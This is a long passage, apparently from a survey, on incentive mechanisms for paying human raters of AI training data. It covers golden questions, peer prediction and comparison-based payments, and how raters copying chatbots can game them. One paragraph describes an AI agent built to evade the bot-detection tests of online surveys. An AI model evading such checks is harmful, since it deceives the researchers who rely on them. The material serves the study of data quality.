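When a golden question has no right answer, it measures whether the rater shares someone else's taste. That may suit a company that wants raters to apply its own preferences, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If a reward model chooses the questions and supplies the answers, the standard comes from whoever labelled that model's training data, so new raters earn their bonus by agreeing with earlier ones. Requiring certainty about the answers limits the damage, because raters with unusual tastes will still usually agree on the clearest cases. But the collector then checks raters only on clear cases and has to assume that they are just as careful with contested ones.

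Unlike mutual information, golden questions expose a rater who consistently picks the worse answer, because she fails every golden question she doesn't recognise as one. A more cunning saboteur would answer the obvious questions correctly and distort only her answers to the contested ones.

Copying from a chatbot is harder to catch. If a reward model is almost certain of an answer, a chatbot will probably get it right too, so a rater who copies every answer should pass. Instructed attention checks are no better at catching this, since Xu and Malkin note that language models can answer typical ones, arguably better than people can. These checks were still among the defences that researchers most often reported to Velutharambath and colleagues.

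Other checks examine how people answer instead of what they answer. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used five such tests, including checks of typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only a program would read. The share of online respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a panel drawn from Mechanical Turk. Among people who took the survey in person, it was 2.4%.

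One AI agent, whose designer knew all the tests, was never caught by the four it tried to evade. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. But some AI training projects reportedly pay over $50 an hour. At that rate, the 8.2 minutes that people took over the survey would be worth about $6.80, which is more than the agent cost. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests, and warn that the tests may miss people who use a chatbot to help with their own answers, as many of the AI trainers in the 2026 reports did.

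### Keeping the answers secret and affordable

Golden questions also become less effective with reuse. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes how workers spot and flag golden questions when they are repeatedly drawn from a small pool. A rater with a list of them can answer those properly and guess the rest. If a collector uses the same hundred questions for thousands of raters, one shared list lets all of them do this.

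Hidden questions are much cheaper to replace when a reward model chooses them. PKU-SafeRLHF has about 83,000 comparisons, so the tenth on which the model is most certain would supply about 8,300 candidates. Experts would still need to check these, because careful raters lose their bonus when the answer key is wrong. Repeated items are cheaper still because they need no answer key.

Some collectors can't use golden questions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) judges them infeasible for feedback from ordinary, anonymous chatbot users, who have no contract and bring their own questions.

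A collector with only a few trusted answers can still use them to encourage many workers to be truthful. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes arranging workers in layers, with a supervisor who checks only the top layer while each layer checks the one below. The supervisor's workload then stays bounded however many workers join, and every worker has a reason to be truthful. Other designs combine a few checks with peer scoring.

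## Paying raters for agreement across many tasks

A collector who has too few questions with known answers can compare raters with each other, but under the 2005 mechanism raters can earn more by giving uninformative reports. In the earlier worked example, half the items are good and careful raters are right 80% of the time. Two honest raters each expect a log score of −0.627. If both write "good" every time without looking at the items, their reports always match and each scores ln 0.68, or −0.386.

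Neither of them gains by changing alone, because writing "bad" would break the match. Theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, in which all raters submit empty or copied reports and each does best by going along. Not all raters have to take part: if the collector picks peers at random and more than 36% of the pool always writes "good", those raters score better than they would if everyone were honest. A smaller group is enough if they also count the effort they save. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) has a similar example, in which 40 out of 100 raters gain by agreeing on a joint strategy in advance.

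Experiments have had mixed results on whether people coordinate on uninformative reports. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites two from 2014. Participants coordinated this way in one, but this didn't seem to be a problem in the other, which offered many possible answers and so made it harder to settle on one.

### A point for the same item, minus a point for different items

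Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to make empty agreement worthless. They were thinking of tasks such as peer grading in online courses, where each person judges several similar items. For two raters who share an item, the collector does the following:

1. He adds a point if their reports on the shared item match.
2. He picks another item that the rater judged and a third item that her peer judged.
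3. He subtracts a point if their reports on these two different items match.

Two raters who always write "good" agree just as often on different items as on the same item, so the penalty for agreeing on different items cancels the bonus for agreeing on the same one. Honest raters agree more often on the same item because they are both judging it.

| What the two raters do | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Expected score |
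|---|---|---|---|
| Both look and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both write "good" every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always writes "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other reports the opposite | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

If looking at an item costs 10 cents' worth of effort, the collector has to pay about 56 cents a point (0.10/0.18).

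The collector also no longer needs to know how common good items are. When 90% of the items were good and the collector believed that half were, the 2005 mechanism rewarded a rater for writing "good" about an item she had judged bad. Here, each report counts once towards a bonus and once towards a penalty. If she truthfully writes "bad", she matches her peer on that item with probability 0.38 and on a different item with probability 0.26, an expected gain of 0.12. If she writes "good" instead, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.74, an expected loss of 0.12. The expected penalty for each answer equals how often peers give it, which cancels the advantage of choosing an answer because it is common.

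But when a batch is lopsided, with 90% of its items good, an honest rater earns only 0.065 points an item, so the collector has to pay about $1.54 a point to cover the same effort.

Always writing "good" is still an equilibrium under this rule, but raters earn nothing from it. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everyone works carefully and reports honestly. They also show that if each item has even a small chance of going to a trustworthy rater, working carefully and reporting honestly is essentially the only equilibrium, even when the collector doesn't know who that rater is.

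These results rest on assumptions that *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists as standard. Raters can't tell items apart before looking at them, and they care only about their average pay minus the cost of their effort. Raters also have to see items in broadly the same way. In the earlier example where 80% of raters like shorter answers, a sincere rater who likes longer ones matches a peer 20% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, so she earns −0.30, less than someone who doesn't read the answers at all.

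### Which pairs of answers count as agreement

With more than two possible answers, exact matching causes a new problem. Imagine that raters say whether an AI model's answer contains a serious error, a minor error or no error, and that they often disagree about how serious an error is. Two honest raters might produce these pairs:

| Pair of reports | On the same item | On different items | Counts as agreement? |
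|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and serious | 12% | 6.25% | Yes |
| Serious and minor | 16% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Minor and minor | 10% | 6.25% | Yes |
| Serious and none | 10% | 25% | No |
| Minor and none | 14% | 25% | No |
| None and none | 38% | 25% | Yes |

If only exact matches count, honest raters earn 0.60 − 0.375 = 0.225. They would earn 0.26 if both wrote "serious" for every error, so the rule rewards them for dropping a distinction the collector asked for.

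Shnayder and colleagues solve this with the correlated agreement mechanism, which counts two answers as agreeing if raters give that pair more often on the same item than on different items. "Serious" and "minor" then count as agreeing, and honest raters earn the full 0.26. No other strategy earns more, because the honest score already includes every pair that would raise it and none that would lower it.

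The collector can learn the list of agreeing pairs from the reports themselves:

1. He divides the items at random into two halves.
2. In one half, he estimates how often each pair of answers occurs on the same item and on different items.
3. He uses the resulting list to score the other half.
4. He then swaps the halves and repeats the process.

This way, a rater's report on an item never affects the list used to score that item. Even if raters could choose the list, they would do best with the one that honest reports produce. The estimates still contain errors, but Shnayder and colleagues prove that with enough items, no strategy is likely to beat honesty by more than a small margin. The number of items that guarantees this grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so a five-point scale may need about 16 times as many items as a yes-or-no question.

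The mechanism removes raters' reason to merge "serious" with "minor", but it doesn't reward them for telling the two apart. Both answers agree with the same set of peer answers, so a rater who notices an error earns 0.26 whichever of the two she writes. Shnayder and colleagues accept this. Their guarantee, which they call informed truthfulness, is that no strategy pays more than honest reporting and that reporting without looking at the task pays strictly less.

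They checked how often these complications arise in 325,523 peer assessments covering 104 questions from 17 online courses. Exact matching would have been safe for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with four or five. Neighbouring grades tended to be correlated, as they probably would be when people rate AI answers on a scale. On roughly half of the questions, no two grades shared the same set of agreeing grades, so treating two grades as one would have lowered raters' pay.

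### The link to mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck showed that this kind of score belongs to the same family as mutual information. Instead of using logarithms, one can add up the absolute differences between how often two reports occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated, and halve the total:

½ Σ | Pr(x,y) − Pr(x) × Pr(y) |

In the worked example, "good, good" and "bad, bad" each have probability 0.34, and the two mismatched pairs each have probability 0.16. If the reports were unrelated, all four pairs would have probability 0.25. Each pair's probability differs from 0.25 by 0.09, so the differences add up to 0.36. Half of that is 0.18, which is what honest raters earn.

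The data processing inequality holds for this quantity too, so merging answers, adding random noise or always giving the same answer can't increase the expected score, as long as the list of agreeing pairs is correct. A rater who tosses a coin on half the items earns 0.09, half the honest score, whereas her ordinary mutual information falls to about a quarter of its honest value. Her pay falls in proportion to the effort she withholds, which makes the rule easier to explain to raters.

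Methods in this family can also miss a rater who consistently swaps "good" and "bad". If the collector learns the list of matching answers from her reports, he will count "good" and "bad" as agreement and pay her 0.18. For her to earn −0.18 instead, he has to require that identical answers count as agreement.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that when there are many items, their mechanisms can make honesty pay best whatever the other raters do. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) shows that 2n items are enough for this guarantee when each item has n possible answers, so four are enough for yes-or-no questions. But if one rater has more possible answers to choose from than her peer, no rule based on a fixed number of items can give this guarantee and still offer both raters meaningful payments.

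### Coordinating on a cheap cue

All these guarantees apply to raters who get one signal about each item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that real items offer many signals. A student who grades an essay can see its length and formatting at a glance. If all the graders base their marks on length, their marks will match more often when they grade the same essay than when they grade different ones, just as careful graders' marks do.

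They prove that if a mechanism uses only the raters' reports and has no prior knowledge of the signals, some situations always exist in which every rater would be better off if they all reported a low-effort cue. Of any two kinds of signal the mechanism could elicit, one pays at least as well as the other. That one could be the low-effort cue, and the other the careful judgment. Because payments depend only on the reports, raters who all report the cue would then earn at least as much as they would for careful judgment, and they would also save effort.

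Chatbots make this objection much more pressing. If two raters copy the same chatbot's labels, and half of those labels are "good", they match on every shared item and half the time when their labels for different items are compared. Each earns 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, the most anyone can earn with two possible answers, compared with 0.18 for honest work.

Copying the chatbot may pay even when every other rater is honest. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters', a lone copier matches an honest peer on 62% of items and earns 0.12 points. At 56 cents a point, the copier gets nearly 7 cents for no effort, while an honest rater gets 10 cents, which only just covers her effort. The collector would need to pay about $1.67 a point to make careful work pay better than copying. If the chatbot were right 80% of the time, as the raters are, no rate would be enough.

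Shnayder and colleagues reply that raters have no incentive to follow a cue if careful judgments vary enough between items and raters agree enough on each item. For example, raters who flag only an obvious formatting fault that appears in 5% of answers agree completely but earn 0.095, about half the honest score. This defence works against cues that rarely vary, but not against a chatbot that gives a balanced mix of labels.

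*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) proposes scoring raters without peers, by comparing a rater's independent attempts at the same task with her attempts at new tasks. Raters then can't collude with each other, but like other self-consistency checks, this may miss someone who copies a chatbot. Other designs discount whatever a chatbot's label already predicts.

### Checking some reports against a trusted evaluator

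Gao and colleagues recommend having trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants, judge a random sample of the items. If a trusted evaluator has judged an item, the collector scores the rater's report against the evaluator's. Otherwise, the collector pays the rater a flat amount. Two of the researchers had already worked on such a system for peer grading and found it worked well in a large class over three years.

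If the collector wants honesty to be the raters' most profitable equilibrium, scoring unchecked items against other raters' answers requires at least as much checking as paying a flat amount for them. Gao and colleagues prove this for every peer-scoring rule they examined.

In the worked example, suppose the collector pays $1 a point, the trusted evaluator is always right, and raters share a balanced cue unrelated to quality. On a checked item, careful work earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 points and following the cue earns nothing. If the collector pays a flat rate for unchecked items, he needs to check a third of all items for the average gain from careful work to cover its 10 cents of effort. If he uses peer scores on the unchecked items instead, raters who all follow the cue earn 50 cents on each one, while honest raters earn 18 cents. He then has to check about 68% of all items for honest work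 to pay better than the cue after subtracting the cost of effort.

The result depends on how much one worries about coordination. If everyone else is honest, peer scoring needs no checks here, because 18 cents already exceeds the cost of effort. Gao and colleagues set a stricter requirement because they want honesty to remain attractive even when raters could all switch to the cue together. In 2016, such a switch might have required some planning, but raters who consult the same chatbot now coordinate without knowing each other.

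Checks become expensive too when the low-effort signal is fairly accurate. A rater who copies a chatbot that is right 70% of the time earns 0.20 points on a checked item, only 0.10 less than a careful rater. At $1 a point, the collector would have to check everything.

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the broader conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They point out that Gao and colleagues hold the payment for a checked item fixed, whereas a collector who triples it can check a third as many items. The theorem also assumes that raters who make no effort agree perfectly and earn more than honest ones, so peer scoring is bound to look useless. But they concede that Gao and colleagues' criticism is strong wherever raters have signals that take little effort to judge, as in AI training, where it is easier to judge how authoritative an answer sounds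 than whether it is true.

### How noisy the scores are

A rule can reward honesty on average and still give individual raters scores that vary widely. In the worked example, an honest rater's score on one item averages 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If the collector counted only matches, the gap between careful work and guessing would be the same, but the standard deviation would be 0.47. The collector therefore needs about twice as many reports to tell a careful rater from a guesser when he subtracts a penalty based on a single randomly chosen pair of items. He can offset part of this increase by averaging the penalty over many pairs.

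Xu, Zhang and colleagues express this cost as the share of items that a collector who knew the correct answers would have to check to motivate raters equally well. They simulated 50 raters who each judged 50 items, with five raters on each item, and took the accuracy of careful work from real crowdsourcing data in which each item had four possible answers. When the collector wanted raters to make 60% of full effort, correlated agreement did slightly worse than checking half the items, while plain matching did better than checking 60% of them.

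This doesn't mean that plain matching is the better rule, because the simulation never tested it on raters who all write the same thing. The simulated raters chose how much effort to make but always reported honestly, and their guesses were unrelated to each other. The simulation does show that protection against such copying requires more judgments from each rater. Correlated agreement caught up as each rater judged more items, because the estimates of which answers go together improved, while plain matching stayed the same. All the peer-scoring rules did badly when everyone was making little effort, since each rater's peers were then mostly noise. A version of mutual information designed to need very few items performed poorly for the same reason, despite its strong guarantees.

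Collectors also want scores to rank raters correctly, especially if the scores decide whom they keep. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested this with simulated and real peer grading, where each student marks only a few pieces of work. Most of the published mechanisms ranked graders poorly compared with simple baselines, and those that ranked them best were also easy to game. Adding a statistical model of how graders make mistakes made some mechanisms both more accurate at ranking and harder to game. Burrell and Schoenebeck point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. Similarly, a rater can lose her job after a run of bad luck even if her scores would be fair on average.

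### When pay is not proportional to the score

In the methods described so far, honesty maximises a rater's average score, which is all that matters if pay is proportional to the score. Many data collectors would rather pay a bonus above a cutoff or dismiss the lowest scorers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that honesty may then no longer be the rater's best choice.

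One of their examples uses correlated agreement on two items, each used once for the bonus and once for the penalty. With the numbers from the worked example, an honest rater has a 5% chance of the worst possible score, −1. If she writes "good" both times, she always scores 0. A rater who would lose her job for scoring −1 is therefore safer writing "good" both times without looking at the items.

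A cutoff can also encourage gambling. The peer truth serum, another peer-scoring rule, pays one point divided by the answer's frequency for each match, so matches on rarer answers earn more. In the batch where 90% of the items are good, a match on "bad" earns 3.8 points and a match on "good" earns 1.4. Honest work averages 1.17 points per item, while always writing "bad" averages 1. But if only the top score on an item earns a bonus, always writing "bad" is the better strategy, because it has a 26% chance of earning that score, compared with 10% for honest work.

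Zhang, Pennock and colleagues therefore require a stronger property, which they call stochastically dominant truthfulness. When the peer is honest, honesty must make a rater at least as likely to reach any given score as any other strategy would. Honesty is then best under every payment rule that never pays less for a higher score, including cutoffs.

The simplest way to achieve this is a lottery. The collector rescales the score to lie between 0 and 1 and uses it as the rater's chance of winning a prize. Because she can only win or lose, she wants the best chance of winning, which means the highest average score. In the worked example, honest work wins 59% of the time and guessing wins 50%.

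But the result of a single lottery reflects little of what the collector has learned about the rater. The researchers measure this loss using sensitivity, which is the change in the average score when effort changes, divided by the score's standard deviation. For plain matching on 100 items, a single lottery cuts sensitivity to a tenth of its original value. The collector keeps much more of the sensitivity if he divides the items into groups, runs a lottery for each group and averages the results. For correlated agreement, this method loses about half the original sensitivity.

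For questions with two possible answers, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues also propose enforced agreement, a rule that needs no lottery. The collector decides in advance how many "good" and "bad" reports he will score. If a rater submits too many of one, he changes some of them at random until the numbers fit, then counts matches with her peer. She gains nothing by giving the popular answer too often, because he will change the surplus at random, and his random choices are worse than her informed ones.

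Consider a rater who looks at 100 items in the batch where 90% are good, and sees 74 as good and 26 as bad. Her expected number of matches with an honest peer is:

| Rule | If she reports honestly | If she always writes "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 68 | 74 |
| Enforced 74 "good" and 26 "bad" | 68 | 61.5 |
| Enforced 50 "good" and 50 "bad" | 54.4 | 50 |

Honesty is the better choice with either target, but its advantage is larger when the target is close to the true proportions. A collector who doesn't know the proportions can use an even split and accept a smaller advantage.

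In simulations based on real labels of chemical compounds, enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the rules with the stronger guarantee, unless the two answers were almost equally common. The researchers then calculated how much a collector would have to pay 50 raters to make a given effort. A fixed bonus for scores above the 75th percentile, combined with enforced agreement, cost less than the best proportional payment under any of the rules they tried. The saving grew as the collector asked for more effort. The calculations assume that raters respond perfectly to incentives, and they don't test whether real raters would understand why the collector was changing some of their answers.

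With more than two possible answers, enforced agreement loses the stronger guarantee, and the peer truth serum with grouped lotteries was the most sensitive rule that kept it. Enforced agreement can also bring back the problem of empty reports, because its guarantee assumes an honest peer. Suppose the collector enforces 74 "good" reports out of 100 on the rater being scored but leaves the peer's reports unchanged. Two raters who always write "good" then match on 74 items, while two honest raters match on 68. Enforcing an even split avoids this, because the raters who always write "good" would match on only 50. But two raters who copy a chatbot whose labels are evenly split would still match on all 100.

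## Paying for comparisons between two AI answers

The rules in the previous section, including correlated agreement, subtract a penalty when two raters' reports on different items agree. That penalty measures chance agreement only if the items are interchangeable and unrelated, and comparisons of AI answers often aren't. Suppose a model writes three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. A rater who prefers A to B has learned that A is probably good, so she expects a peer to prefer A to C. The results of the two comparisons therefore tend to be correlated.

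If every comparison comes from a different prompt, the collector can shuffle the order of the answers and the earlier rules may still work. Problems arise when comparisons share answers, as they do when a collector wants to rank several answers or several models. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use this overlap in *Carrot and Stick*. They assume that preferences are transitive (roughly, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), rather than that tasks are identical.

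### The bonus-penalty payment

To pay a rater who compared A with B, the collector does the following:

1. He picks a third answer, C.
2. He finds one peer who compared C with B and another who compared C with A.
3. He writes each choice as +1 or −1. The rater's choice, s, is +1 if she preferred A to B. The first peer's choice, t, is +1 if that peer preferred C to B, and the second peer's choice, u, is +1 if that peer preferred C to A.
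4. He pays the rater s × t − s × u.

The payment is always 2, 0 or −2, and he can add 2 to every payment so that nobody owes him money. The formula looks arbitrary until one lists what the two peers' choices imply together:

| Preferred by the peer who saw B and C | Preferred by the peer who saw A and C | Implied order of A and B | Pay for choosing A | Pay for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | A is better | 2 | −2 |
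| B | C | B is better | −2 | 2 |
| C | C | None | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | None | 0 | 0 |

The rater's choice affects her pay only when the peers' choices together rank C between A and B. She then earns 2 if she agrees with the order they imply and loses 2 if her choice completes a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Each rater needs to compare only one pair, and nobody else has to compare the same pair. But the collector also needs the two linking comparisons. Chen and colleagues show that the collector can always add them to an existing plan by collecting at most six times as many comparisons.

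### Why honesty pays, in numbers

Suppose one of the three answers is strong, one middling and one weak, and the rater doesn't know which is which before she reads them. Raters prefer the strong answer to the middling one 75% of the time, the middling one to the weak one 75% of the time, and the strong one to the weak one 90% of the time. These figures fit the Bradley-Terry-Luce model exactly.

All six rankings are equally likely at first. Once she has read A and B and prefers A, Bayes' rule gives her these beliefs:

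| True ranking, best first | Her belief | Chance a peer prefers C to B | Chance a peer prefers C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 25.0% | 25% | 10% |
| A, C, B | 30.0% | 75% | 25% |
| C, A, B | 25.0% | 90% | 75% |
| B, A, C | 8.3% | 10% | 25% |
| B, C, A | 3.3% | 25% | 75% |
| C, B, A | 8.3% | 75% | 90% |
| Average, weighted by her belief | | 59.2% | 40.8% |

The payment works if C is more likely to beat B than to beat A, given that she prefers A to B. This is true in each of the first three rankings, where A really is better. The last three are the same rankings with A and B swapped, so the gap between the two probabilities is the same size but negative. Her preference for A makes each of the first three rankings more likely than its swapped version, so the average gap is positive.

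If her peers are honest, she therefore expects 2 × (0.592 − 0.408) = 0.37 points for reporting honestly, −0.37 for reporting the opposite and nothing for tossing a coin. If she values the effort of reading the answers at 10 cents, the collector has to pay about 27 cents a point to make up for it. Individual payments are noisy. An honest rater gets 2 points 30% of the time, nothing 59% of the time and −2 points 11% of the time.

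With the same numbers, the earlier rule would make a rater's pay depend on the order in which the collector happened to list the answers in someone else's task. A rater matches an honest peer on the same pair 69% of the time. If the collector took the penalty from the peer's comparison of A and C, her expected score would be 0.10 when he listed A first in that pair and 0.28 when he listed C first.

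Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under their payment, and that no other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more. Raters who all report the opposite of what they think earn the same as honest raters, as they would under mutual information. The researchers also prove that their formula is the only one that works whenever the key inequality holds, except for versions that rescale it or add amounts the rater can't influence.

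### The transitivity condition

The proof needs strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if more than half of raters prefer A to B and more than half prefer B to C, the share who prefer A to C must be larger than either of those shares. The example meets this condition because 90% is larger than 75%.

A collector who trains an ordinary reward model already assumes that if answer A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by more than either of those margins. Such a model gives each answer a single number, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes, so the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) bases its rankings on nearly the same condition.

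Honest raters can expect to lose points even when the majority puts the answers in a consistent order. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the best answer beats the middle one 90% of the time and the middle one beats the worst 90% of the time, but the best beats the worst only 60% of the time. This might happen if the best and worst answers are so different that people struggle to compare them. In this example, an honest rater expects to lose 0.21 points, but she would expect to gain 0.21 by lying.

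Actual cycles have the same effect, and they can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters care most about accuracy and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. Another third care most about tone and rank them B, C, A, and the rest want brevity and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. In this case, honest raters lose 0.22 points on average.

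A few such cases do little harm if raters can't recognise them. If 10% of triples were cyclic like this and the rest were like the main example, honest work would earn 0.31 points instead of 0.37. Cycles would have to make up more than 60% of triples before lying paid better. The collector could also remove cycles before training, as *Taming the Judge* (2025) does with the preferences of AI judges, but this wouldn't change what raters expected to earn when they made their choices.

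### A test on sushi rankings

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They focused on 249 women of similar age and regional background to limit differences in taste. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two peers at random, calculated her payment, and averaged it over 100 draws.

The average payment was 0.137 points, and 76% of the women earned a positive amount. When the researchers replaced everyone's answers with coin tosses, about half earned a positive amount. Results for all 5,000 people were almost the same, with an average of 0.138 points and 79% earning a positive amount. In smaller groups, that share ranged from 70% to 84%.

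The payment worked even though strong transitivity often failed. Among the 249 women, only 69% of the triples were strongly transitive, compared with 77% in the whole survey, although every triple had a consistent majority order. Judging the payment by whether this strict condition holds can therefore underestimate how well it performs on average.

Even when the average payment is positive, someone with unusual tastes may expect a negative one. Reversing all her choices would reverse the sign of her payment, so she would gain by lying. If all the women had the same prospects, luck alone would leave roughly one in six without a positive payment after 100 draws. The actual figure was nearly one in four, which suggests that some would have done better by misreporting.

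The test also couldn't show how people respond to the payment, because nobody was paid this way when they ranked the sushi. Each person gave a complete ranking, so her choices could never contradict each other. A rater who makes hundreds of separate comparisons will sometimes contradict herself.

### When raters also choose their effort

Chen and colleagues assume the rater has already formed a preference and only has to decide what to report. In the July 2025 workshop paper *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan let raters choose both how much effort to make and whether to be truthful. Their model otherwise follows the assumptions of reward modelling, so the payment rule and the training method are based on the same view of human preferences.

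Manyika and colleagues define three properties that a payment rule should have. "Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility" concerns equilibria in which raters report without looking. "ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility" is a version of the usual requirement that honesty be a rater's best choice when the others are honest. "Effort competitiveness" concerns whether raters have reason to work hard. They propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties, so it is still a research proposal that collectors can't yet rely on.

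The bonus-penalty payment encourages honest reports if the transitivity condition holds, but it does not rule out uninformed equilibria. If all the other raters toss coins, a rater's expected payment is zero whatever she reports, so she has no reason to read the answers. The 2005 mechanism is worse here because uninformed reports can earn more than honest ones.

Encouraging effort is harder, because the reward for one rater's work depends on how hard her peers work. In the example, suppose the peers read only half of their pairs and toss a coin for the rest. Careful work then earns her 0.18 points instead of 0.37. At 27 cents a point, she gets 5 cents for effort that she values at 10 cents, so she stops reading too. If the collector doubles the rate to 55 cents, careful work is worth her while as long as her peers read more than half of their pairs. Chen and colleagues think their payment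 could be extended to a choice between working and not working, but say that more levels of effort would need further assumptions.

### Near ties

Under the bonus-penalty payment, raters earn almost nothing for honest work on close comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the strong answer to the middling one 55% of the time, the middling one to the weak one 55% of the time, and the strong one to the weak one 60% of the time. Honest work then earns 0.02 points, so the collector would have to pay about $5 a point to cover 10 cents' worth of effort. A rater who sees at a glance that two answers are similar is better off picking either one without further effort.

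That may be acceptable if the answers really are equally good, but two answers can look alike when only one contains a false claim. Liu, Pan and colleagues point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that a forced choice also discards useful replies such as "tied" and "slightly better", and they train reward models on these finer grades instead. The bonus-penalty payment for comparisons cannot reward an honest "tied", because it accepts only two replies and assumes that one item is always at least slightly better.

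### Raters with different tastes

Chen and colleagues assume that raters are alike. They consider this reasonable for judging the quality of AI answers, but not for polarised subjects such as politics. In their example, someone who loves new technology may earn more by hiding her preference, because her pay depends on two people who want a cheap, reliable phone.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements in the preference datasets they examined came from factors such as unclear tasks or the style of the answers. This challenges the usual assumption that disagreement is simply noise.

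In the earlier case, 80% of raters like shorter answers and 20% like longer ones. If the three answers differ only in length, a rater who likes short answers and says so expects to earn 0.40 points. A rater who likes long answers expects −0.40 if she says so, which is worse than guessing, and 0.40 if she pretends to like short ones.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when raters' tastes differ, their pooled choices between two answers don't reveal the population's average preference, even if everyone reports honestly. The researchers propose also using the time each choice takes.

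### Length and polish

A rater can see which answer is longer or better formatted without reading either. If all raters pick the longer answer, their choices never form a cycle, and each rater expects 0.67 points. Honest raters earn 0.37 and put in more effort. Chen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it compares only strategies that start from the rater's real judgment. Gao and colleagues found the same problem in earlier peer-scoring rules. Shuffling the answers doesn't help because their length stays visible.

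Always picking the longer answer can also be profitable when everyone else is honest. If the longer answer is better 60% of the time, regardless of how much the two differ in quality, a rater who uses this shortcut earns 0.11 points. At 27 cents a point, she gets about 3 cents for no work, while a careful rater barely covers the cost of her effort. The collector would have to raise the rate to about 38 cents a point to make reading the answers worthwhile. He could also choose pairs of similar length and formatting, but he would then learn less about the answers people actually see.

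### Asking for a ranking instead

A simpler payment is possible if each rater ranks several answers. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay a rater according to how many pairs of answers she and a peer put in the same order. She has no idea in advance which answer the others will favour, unlike a rater with an unusual experience in the 2005 setting, so her own judgment is the best guide to their rankings.

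With the three answers from the main example, two honest raters agree on 2.07 of the three pairs on average, while a rater who guesses agrees with her peer on 1.5. Honesty also gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score, so the collector can safely pay a bonus for scores above a cutoff. The rule allows some raters to be more accurate than others, but each must be more likely to see two answers in their true order than in reverse, so it doesn't protect a rater with the opposite taste. It also requires at least two raters to judge the same pairs, which the bonus-penalty payment doesn't.

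In tests on simulated rankings and the sushi data, this payment responded more strongly to the quality of a rater's work, relative to its noise, than the other rules the researchers tried. But the proof that honesty pays best overall assumes that raters can't coordinate on an outside ordering of the answers, such as ranking them by length, which would make the raters agree on all three pairs.

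## Scoring labels when raters may copy from a chatbot

Programs that detect AI-written text look for traces of a chatbot's style, which a multiple-choice label doesn't have. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed AI use by crowdworkers, 64% mentioned an AI-like writing style, 64% unusually fast work, and 32% close similarity between different workers' answers. Of these signs, only speed and similarity apply to labels, and raters can easily disguise their speed. Xu and Malkin found that records of copying and pasting revealed chatbot use fairly reliably, but a rater who clicks on a label has no text to paste.

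The remaining sign of copying is similarity between raters' labels, but careful raters' labels resemble each other too. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how much two raters agree beyond what a chatbot's labels would explain.

### Comparing items with the same chatbot label

Their rule, the conditioned correlated agreement mechanism, adapts the one by Shnayder and colleagues, which rewards agreement on the same item and penalises agreement on different items. The change is in which items the collector uses for the penalty:

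1. The collector has a chatbot label the items.
2. He sorts the items into groups according to the chatbot's label.
3. Within each group, he works out which pairs of answers count as agreement. For a yes-or-no question, he can simply count identical answers.
4. For each item the rater judged, he picks a peer who also judged it and adds a point if their answers agree.
5. He picks another item from the same group that the peer judged, and subtracts a point if the rater's answer to the first item agrees with the peer's answer to this one.
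6. He averages the points within each group, then averages the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose again that half the items are good and raters are right 80% of the time. The chatbot is also right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes. Of the items it labels "good", 80% are good, so a careful rater calls 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them good. Two careful raters match on the same item 68% of the time, as before. On different items from this group, they match 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5% of the time. Honest work therefore earns 0.68 − 0.565 = 0.115 points. The result is the same for items the chatbot labels "bad".

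A rater who copies the chatbot gives the same answer to every item in a group. Her answer matches her peer's as often when they rate different items as when they rate the same one, so she earns nothing.

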